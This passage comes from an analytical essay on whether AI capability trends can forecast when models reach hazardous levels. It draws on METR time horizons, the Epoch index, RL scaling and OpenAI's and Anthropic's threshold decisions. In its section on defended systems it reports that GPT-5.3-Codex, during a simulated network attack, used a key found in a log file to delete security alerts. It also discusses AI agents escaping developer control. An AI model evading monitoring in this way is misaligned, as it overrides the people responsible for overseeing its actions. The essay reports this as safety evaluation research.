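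The estimated date of the change, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview, so it is hard to credit the change entirely to reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten GPT-4 Turbo by five points without reasoning training. Progress may have begun to accelerate for some other reason, or the estimated date may be wrong. The early scores have very wide error ranges, and Epoch AI notes that its method looks for one sudden change, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

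Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more careful comparison, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, used it to predict later results, then repeated this with later cutoffs. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors in the six months after each cutoff.

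On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each of these measures, so the data don't show whether progress jumped or gradually accelerated. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, so there was no sign of a break.

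### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how tests turn ability into a score. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is again the logistic function and *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose all the questions on a test have the same difficulty, *a* is 1, and ability starts four units below that difficulty and rises by one unit a year. The yearly scores would be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Scores would rise more evenly on a test with a wide spread of difficulties, and METR's tasks range in length from a second to many hours.

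But this effect cannot explain the jump in mathematics. The rise on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, which came with a single announcement, multiplied the odds of success about fifteenfold. A rise from 20% to 80% does the same, so the two are about equally large on the scale that Epoch AI's formula uses for ability.

The new training also helped some abilities far more than others. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. On the overall index, o1-preview was only about one point ahead of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for these conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have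 missed a break.

Even on one measure, whether the change is visible can depend on the choice of tasks. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, the horizon doubled about every 175 days on METR's original tasks and about every 117 days on the revised tasks. In early 2025, someone could reasonably have concluded from the original tasks that reasoning models had continued the old trend, but with the revised tasks could have concluded that they had broken it.

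Lewis doubts that the index is a neutral measure here, because its intervals depend on modelling assumptions and its benchmarks are not independent of the models. This is a good reason not to put much weight on the exact figure of 90%, but a weaker reason to dismiss the acceleration, which also appears in METR's time horizons.

### One steady curve or a new rate

Skeptics can cite this history as evidence. Bigger pre-training runs supplied most of the progress up to GPT-4, and reinforcement learning supplied much of the progress after that, yet a single doubling time describes METR's results since 2019 fairly well. Companies have strong reasons to look for a new method when the old one becomes expensive. If successive methods together produce one steady trend, a forecaster can extend it without knowing the next method.

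The other reading is that the rate changed and nobody could have learned the new rate from the old data. A forecaster who started from GPT-4 Turbo's index score of 127 in April 2024 and added 8 points a year would have expected about 138 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, which the forecast would have put in early 2027. Starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro instead reduces the error to one year. The exercise is artificial because Epoch AI calculated the early scores afterwards, but a real forecaster would have had no better way to find the new rate.

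Epoch AI's best-fitting curve has the same limitation. It needs separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and in mid-2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to. A forecaster who suspected something like o1 was coming would still have had to guess how much it would add.

The evidence favours a change in the rate of progress, at least in mathematics and programming. The case for one steady curve depends heavily on averaging over many years, and an average can stay nearly constant while the current rate doubles. The case also rests on little history, because language models have been through only one change of method on this scale. The second method arrived in time to replace the first, but that doesn't show that a third will arrive in time or add about as much.

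Still, the break was limited in size and was soon noticed. METR published a faster rate for recent models in March 2025, six months after o1-preview, and the index has grown steadily since. A forecaster who had allowed for twice the old rate of progress would have expected between 148 and 149 points when GPT-5 came out, close to the actual score. Trends seem to predict performance well between changes of method and to fail for some months after one. Whether the next failure would be as mild depends on what causes these changes and whether anyone can predict the causes.

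### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers have long been able to predict the results of a pre-training run from smaller runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning predictable in the same way. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

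They found that the pass rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as the training compute *C* grows:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling the method approaches, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model has made two thirds of that gain at twice *C*ₘ and 91% at ten times *C*ₘ.

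In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the extended curve closely. The researchers also fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run and successfully predicted its results up to 45,000. This is good evidence that a developer who has settled on a stable method can predict the gains from training longer with it.

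It is much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the next method. The formula assumes a fixed model, fixed training data and a fixed recipe, and different recipes had different ceilings. One small technical fix, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A curve fitted to the old recipe would not have predicted that increase. Some methods that looked better in short runs were also worse in long ones.

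The tests also covered a small range of compute. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to two or three times the compute used to fit their curves, while OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such extrapolations are highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but vary more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Coding and planning are much closer than mathematics to what METR's time horizons measure.

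Outsiders also rarely see the curves. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of performance against reinforcement-learning compute without numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI could have used the full version to forecast o3, but a regulator with only the published chart could not. A developer may therefore be able to predict a capability that surprises a government.

### Longer thinking

*METR Time Horizons* discusses an argument by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that recent progress has come mainly from letting models think for longer, in which case progress should soon slow. The post notes that others dispute this. Ord's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model a hundred times as much computing to think about each problem raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised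 it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning adds some ability even when answers stay the same length. But in Ord's account, it helped the first reasoning models mainly by letting them make good use of a chain of thought about thirty times as long. Companies pay for training once, but they pay for longer thinking every time somebody uses the model.

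Ord also explains why the early gains from reinforcement learning added little to total training compute, and why he thinks this could not last. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's figures suggested that its Grok 4 had reached parity in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, so the period in which it added little to the total was bound to be short.

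Ord's argument is compatible with the results of Khatri and colleagues. Returns can be poor and still follow a predictable curve, and an S-shaped curve has a ceiling anyway. If Ord is right, someone who understood what caused the acceleration could have predicted that this source of progress would weaken, which the trend line alone could not have shown.

In October 2025 he argued that progress would slow, but the index rose at least as fast over the following year as before. His account of where the first gains came from could still be right, because other sources may have taken over. But his missed forecast shows how hard it is to predict total gains from one cause, even for someone who may have understood that cause well.

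*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the view that thinking is important. It tested models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning, and required them to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 did best, with a 50% time horizon of just over three minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about once a year for six years, and the median projection is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

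Doubling every year gives a 64-fold increase over six years, while METR's long-run rate gives more than 2,000-fold. The gap suggests that much of models' progress comes from working through problems in writing, and that their underlying ability has grown more slowly.

However, the two studies used different tasks. Many of METR's tasks take dozens of actions, with feedback after each, while Gould and colleagues asked questions that a model can answer in one go. METR's agents could also write out their reasoning before o1, so the difference between the studies' results does not measure what reasoning models added. Testing the same models on the same tasks, with and without written reasoning, would be much more informative.

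### Models that keep learning

The next change of method could be continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as people use it. Current models can take in a limited amount of text during a session and keep none of it in their weights afterward. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes some partial substitutes: products that carry notes about the user from one session to the next, summaries that Claude writes for itself, and a coding model that the company Cursor updates several times a day. As of December 2025, no company had released a general model that learns from everyday use as a person does.

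Continual learning might do little more than improve a model's memory, but it could also add abilities. Wilf-Townsend describes a model that passes a safety test because it lacks the ability to help with biological weapons, then slowly acquires that ability over months of work in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory. There might eventually be as many different models as users.

METR's trend would be a poor guide to models that learn on the job, because METR times people who are new to a project and tests agents that also start afresh. Such a model might gain the advantage of an employee who already knows the code, without any change in its score at release. The trend could stay smooth while the models in use performed better than it predicts. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and old data on models that cannot learn this way contain no information about it.

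### AI that speeds up AI research

A break could also come from AI systems that help to build their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute. Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher when developers need less compute to reach a given ability. The rate at which they improve it is Ȧ, and *C* now stands for the capability of the models. The acceleration sustains itself if

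ε(Ȧ, *A*) + ε(Ȧ, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity named rises when the other rises by 1%. The term on the left measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is well below 1 in most industries because ideas become harder to find. The product measures the loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make models more capable and those models speed up the search for better algorithms. This loop is weak if either of its links is. For example, a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back however good the models become.

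Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% a point since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 15 points in a year, research becomes 3.6 times as productive at 9% a point, and about 8 times as productive at 15%. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so its distance from 15% is not a reliable safety margin.

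Two months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic, after about eleven weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but considered that figure very uncertain.

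METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so it included most of the acceleration that came with reasoning models. If the finding is right, the rate of progress at Anthropic doubled again. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

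The public trend gave little sign of this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that one can make a case from released models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger also says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If so, the rate surprised people who followed the trends closely.

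Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. Cotra argues that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so if the pace of overall progress has doubled because of algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and this compute matter equally, the effect of extra labour grows with its square root, so AI must make researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

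Cotra says that, extrapolated naively, this would lead to superintelligence within a year. The reasoning is logical, but each step depends on an assumption that could greatly change the answer. For instance, if labour's share were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the four-to-nine range would fall to roughly three to five. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence.

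Outsiders therefore cannot examine the cause of the curve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the decision to withhold what was driving the speed-up. He wrote that publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason, but without this information a government cannot judge from public evidence whether the new rate will last.

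### Slowdown

Progress could also fall below the trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may limit that growth. METR saw nothing at Anthropic that looked like a major obstacle over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Companies might also slow down deliberately, which no curve fitted to past models could predict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to do this in September 2026.

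Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* thought growth in the time horizon at the 80% success rate was already slowing. In their reading, the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizon showed no such change. METR later found that reasonable changes to the fitted curve can double the 80% horizons of recent models, so the apparent slowdown may have come from how the curve was fitted.

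If growth slowed, forecasts based on the recent rate would predict each level of the horizon too early, which is much less dangerous for a safety regulator than the error in the forecasts of 2025. But a slowdown would not undo the earlier acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* works through a case in which the horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven. At the end of the two years, the horizon is about ten times as long as it would have been at the slower rate, and every later level arrives about two years earlier than the old trend had predicted.

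## From a trend to the date a hazardous level is reached

Premise 4 of the skeptics' reply is that a forecaster can use the trend to predict when models will reach a hazardous level. This requires a growth rate and the point on the trend's scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers define hazardous levels in words, such as being able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. Nobody has established what time horizon corresponds to such a description, so a forecaster has to guess.

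### How an uncertain level becomes an uncertain date

Suppose the best models now have a time horizon of *h*₀, which doubles every *T* months. After *t* months the horizon is *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to the hazardous level *H* and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

*t* = *T* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀)

Now suppose the forecaster knows only that *H* lies between some value *L* and *k* times that value. The gap between the earliest and latest dates is

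*T* × log₂(*kL*/*h*₀) − *T* × log₂(*L*/*h*₀) = *T* × log₂ *k*

*L* and *h*₀ cancel, so the gap is the same whether the level is close or far away. The table shows the gap in months for a doubling time of four months, which is near most recent estimates, and for one of seven months, the long-run figure on METR's tasks.

| Uncertainty about the hazardous level | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
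|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Factor of 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Factor of 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

Exponential growth in time horizons helps the skeptics a good deal, because a tenfold uncertainty about the hazardous level then makes the date uncertain by only a year or two. Even a crude guess at the level therefore gives a date usable for long-term planning. If horizons instead grew by a fixed number of hours each year, starting from almost nothing, the wait would also be uncertain by a factor of ten, so a level that might be a year away might also be ten years away.

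Knowing the hazardous level to within a factor of ten may not help a regulator who has to decide about particular models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least six other models in between. A regulator with that estimate could not have said which of these models would be the first to reach the hazardous level.

The rule also treats the doubling time as known. Suppose the best models have a 40-hour horizon and the hazardous level is somewhere between 100 and 1,000 hours. Models would reach that level in 5 to 19 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 9 to 33 months if it doubles every seven. A forecaster who does not know which rate will hold has to allow for anything from five months to nearly three years.

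### Horizons in other domains

The time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, most of which it had not designed. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks, then calculated which horizon would produce the published score. The estimates are noisy, but they differ between domains by far more than the noise.

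On science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tests of using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. By the rule above, that gap is a delay of 21 to 27 months at a four-month doubling time, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

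The growth rates also differed, which is harder to allow for than a constant delay. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, and its time horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a factor-of-ten uncertainty about the level makes the date uncertain by five and a half years. On some tests the time horizon was not a useful measure. For example, models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on those about short ones, so there was no length at which they began to fail.

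METR did not find a domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which favours the skeptics. But forecasters still need to know which domain a danger belongs to. An attack on a company might require finding software flaws, clicking through unfamiliar programs and deceiving employees, and the horizon for the whole attack could be closer to the shortest of the horizons for those three skills than to the longest. METR had not estimated horizons for tests of dangerous abilities, but it listed two such tests, one on attacking web software and one on laboratory protocols, as ideas for later work.

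The gap can be large within software as well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on a class of software tasks with easily checked results is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The writer, who follows such measurements closely, had expected a factor of about 4 and thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. At a four-month doubling time, the error of expecting 4 instead of 20 amounts to about nine months.

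### How reliable a dangerous model has to be

In its original paper, METR found that 80% horizons followed a similar trend to 50% horizons but were roughly five times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a danger that requires 80% success would therefore arrive about nine months after the 50% horizon reached the same task length. If they double every seven months, the delay would be about sixteen months.

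Some dangers may require much higher reliability. An agent trying to survive outside its developer's control would have to pay its bills, avoid detection and recover from errors day after day, and one bad mistake could end the attempt. A 99% horizon might be the relevant measure, but METR's author says that nobody can estimate it with present tasks. A tester would need about 300 very different tasks at each range of lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

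For a model with a 12-hour horizon and the steepness used in the earlier examples, the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. This isn't believable, because the curve has only two adjustable values and the results in its middle mostly determine its shape. METR notes that, for the same reason, better results on the hardest tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon.

Other dangers arise at success rates below 50%. An attacker trying to break into a computer network may need to succeed only once, provided the failures go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model passes a simulated network attack if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. On a separate test of flaws in web applications, OpenAI uses the average success rate of single attempts, because an attacker who fails often is easier to detect. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has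 a 56% chance of passing the first kind of test but would average only 5% on the second. A single trend line would therefore not show that the same model could be dangerous to a target that misses failed attempts but harmless to one that notices them.

### Defended systems

Even a test in the right domain, at the right success rate, can differ from the situation in which harm would occur. AISI writes that its cyber trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how the measured skills will carry over to defended systems. OpenAI's simulated networks have little of the monitoring and clutter of a real one. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's network scenarios, but it solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular, which tested planning and recovery from errors.

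When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assumed that agents do worse in real settings than on tests, so it treated test results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in practice. It cited earlier agents that could solve hard hour-long programming tasks but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It also cited its early 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, although the models by then had hour-long horizons.

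That assumption is sensible for messy work, but it has to hold for the particular danger being assessed. OpenAI's scenario results also include successes that its testers had not planned. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then finished the task. A defended system with an overlooked weakness could be easier to attack than its designers believe, so a test can underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

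### The biology trial

Physical work is even harder to predict from a computer test. Models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge, but making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how much language models help beginners with practical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

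For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

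The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but there were only nine successes, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates, with models to without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

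Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The group with models also grew cells about six days sooner, got further on average, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

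Hardly anyone had expected so few successes. In a companion survey, biologists, other specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how often beginners would succeed and how much models would help them. Their predictions overstated the danger, unlike most of the trend forecasts discussed earlier, which predicted slower progress than occurred.

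The trial is not evidence that the danger remains small. Participants with model access used mid-2025 models after four hours of training in using them, and 40% of them never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, because better models, tools and users could all increase the benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they lacked was hard to get from a text conversation.

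For premise 4, the trial shows that written test scores cannot yet be converted into a level of practical help. The relationship between the two may also change suddenly. On the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. If later models get these details right, more beginners may finish the whole process even though scores on general biology tests rise only slightly. Establishing a useful trend would require repeating such trials with new models, because this trial provides only one data point, with wide uncertainty.

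### Where forecasters put the level

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by forecasting a danger that consists mainly of software work. Automating AI research is the obvious example, because it would happen on computers inside the companies that build the models. METR regards it as a possible step towards AI systems escaping human control.

METR considered a 20-hour horizon too short for this danger. It was concerned about AI making researchers more than ten times as productive. If people still have to check an agent's code in detail, the checking alone takes more than a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken, so the speed-up stays below tenfold. METR concluded that the danger would require nearly full automation of engineering with very little oversight. It thus gave a horizon it considered safe, but not the one at which it would expect the danger to begin.

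The AI Futures Project does choose such a level for its forecast of when AI could replace a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years of human work, but in early 2026 he reduced the figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, dividing the level by three brings the date forward by about six months under the rule.

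METR's 20 hours at 50% reliability is equivalent to about five hours at 80%, while Kokotajlo's year is about 2,000 working hours. Nearly nine doublings separate them, which would take about three years at four months per doubling. The two figures are compatible because METR was naming a level it thought safe and Kokotajlo a level he thought sufficient to replace programmers. But during those three years, a regulator could not tell from the horizon alone whether research had become dangerously automated.

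It is also unclear what such long horizons mean, because most projects that last months or years involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's author says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over time.

Kokotajlo's forecast also depends on growth speeding up. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, so it was nearly eleven doublings short of a year's work. At a steady four months each, these doublings would take until the second half of 2029, but his median date was mid-2028. His fellow forecaster Eli Lifland, who used a doubling time of 4.5 months, had a median of mid-2030. Their model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before, and METR's author notes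 that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

A simplified calculation shows why the parameter has such a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) months. Eleven doublings take 27 months if *r* is 0.9, 44 if every doubling takes the same time, and 74 if *r* is 1.1. Data on past horizons can hardly distinguish these cases, because a 10% change per doubling is small compared with the errors in METR's measurements.

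The skeptics can point out that the disagreement in these forecasts is about years, and that everyone involved expects horizons of weeks and months first. Someone worried about surprise can reply that Kokotajlo changed his required level by a factor of three after seeing one new model. The forecast depends on that level, and he had originally set it by making a judgment about models that did not yet exist.

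### OpenAI's decisions on cyberattack skills

Developers' past decisions about whether a model had reached a hazardous level show how much the trends helped. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, sets a High and a Critical level for cyberattack skills. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

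OpenAI anticipated the High level. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected models to reach High "in the near future". In December, it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model might reach that level. It cited scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The best score had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

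Two months later OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass all three of its "canary" tests. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

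GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges, so the trend in those scores did not decide whether it qualified as High. The older model had failed to qualify because its attacks were not consistent enough. On the test OpenAI uses for consistency, the score rose only from 87% to 90%, which is about three more successes in 102 attempts. The newer model improved more on the simulated networks, where it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, up from 53%. OpenAI had been right to expect High soon, but the curve it had published did not include the test results that settled the question.

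OpenAI had much less notice of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. By then its own staff had begun to use Astra, and the company was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet new security controls.

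On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data. OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, Astra found unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, with stronger protections against misuse.

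OpenAI went from treating one model as High to declaring another Critical in just under seven months. At a four-month doubling time, that is less than two doublings. Anyone who knows the hazardous level only to within a factor of four is uncertain about the date by two full doublings, or eight months, which is longer than the time OpenAI took to go from High to Critical.

### Anthropic's decisions on weapons

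Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments that require stricter safeguards for a model that exceeds a certain level of ability. It applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

The current policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had made the same decision about Mythos 5 in June. It called the question much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that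 Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These statements suggest that models were getting closer to CB-2, but they include no number that a forecaster could extrapolate. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, found that the Mythos 5.1 decision rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to show the strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance that CB-2 would require. Such exercises may be the best available evidence about expert work, but they are expensive, and experts may reach different conclusions.

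The wording of the level has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of Anthropic's documents, reports that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If ConductAtlas describes the change correctly, the new level sounds harder to reach, so a forecaster who had managed to predict a date for the old level would need to make a new prediction.

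### Whether anyone forecast the crossings

OpenAI's warning about the High level is the skeptics' best example. The company saw rapid improvement and prepared for its models to reach High, which they did about two months later. It says it gave a similar warning in June 2025, when its models were approaching High for biology. In these cases there was plenty of warning, as Narayanan expected, and a government that read the warnings could have prepared too.

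But OpenAI gave no date for High, and its December plan did not cover Critical. AISI's trend, and the two models that had exceeded it by May, gave reason to expect further rapid gains in cyberattack skills, though AISI did not claim to know when those gains would amount to a particular danger. OpenAI and Anthropic tested finished or nearly finished models and then decided that the models had reached, or might have reached, the hazardous levels. Neither company published a forecast that converted a trend into a date in any of these cases.

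Premise 4 therefore fails in the form the skeptics' argument requires. A trend can indicate that a hazardous level may be near, and for software work it can narrow the range of dates to a few years. For biological weapons, there is not yet a trend to extend in how much practical help models provide, and the best evidence about the newest models is the judgment of the people who test them.

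## What the dispute implies for testing and safety rules

If all four premises of the skeptics' reply were true, surprise would be a weak ground for regulation, but frontier models might still need special rules. The trends are evidence only that progress is forecastable, not that it is safe or that rules are unnecessary.

Researchers might forecast that AI models will be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus by March 2028. That forecast would make people safer only if someone used the time to prepare. Rules would be needed unless the people able to prepare did so without being legally required to.

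Unexpected abilities were also only one of the three reasons that Anderljung and colleagues gave for regulating frontier models. They also argued that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, because users keep finding ways around its safeguards, and that models spread quickly. When Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on several websites within a week. A perfect forecast of LLaMA's abilities would not have stopped the leak. Forecasts can help developers design safeguards against the misuse of an expected ability, but they do not solve either problem.

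A developer may also foresee a danger and still be unwilling to act alone. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which justifies its decision to keep going. But if the argument is right, it would be a reason for common rules even if every developer knew exactly what its next model could do.

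### Waiting for evidence

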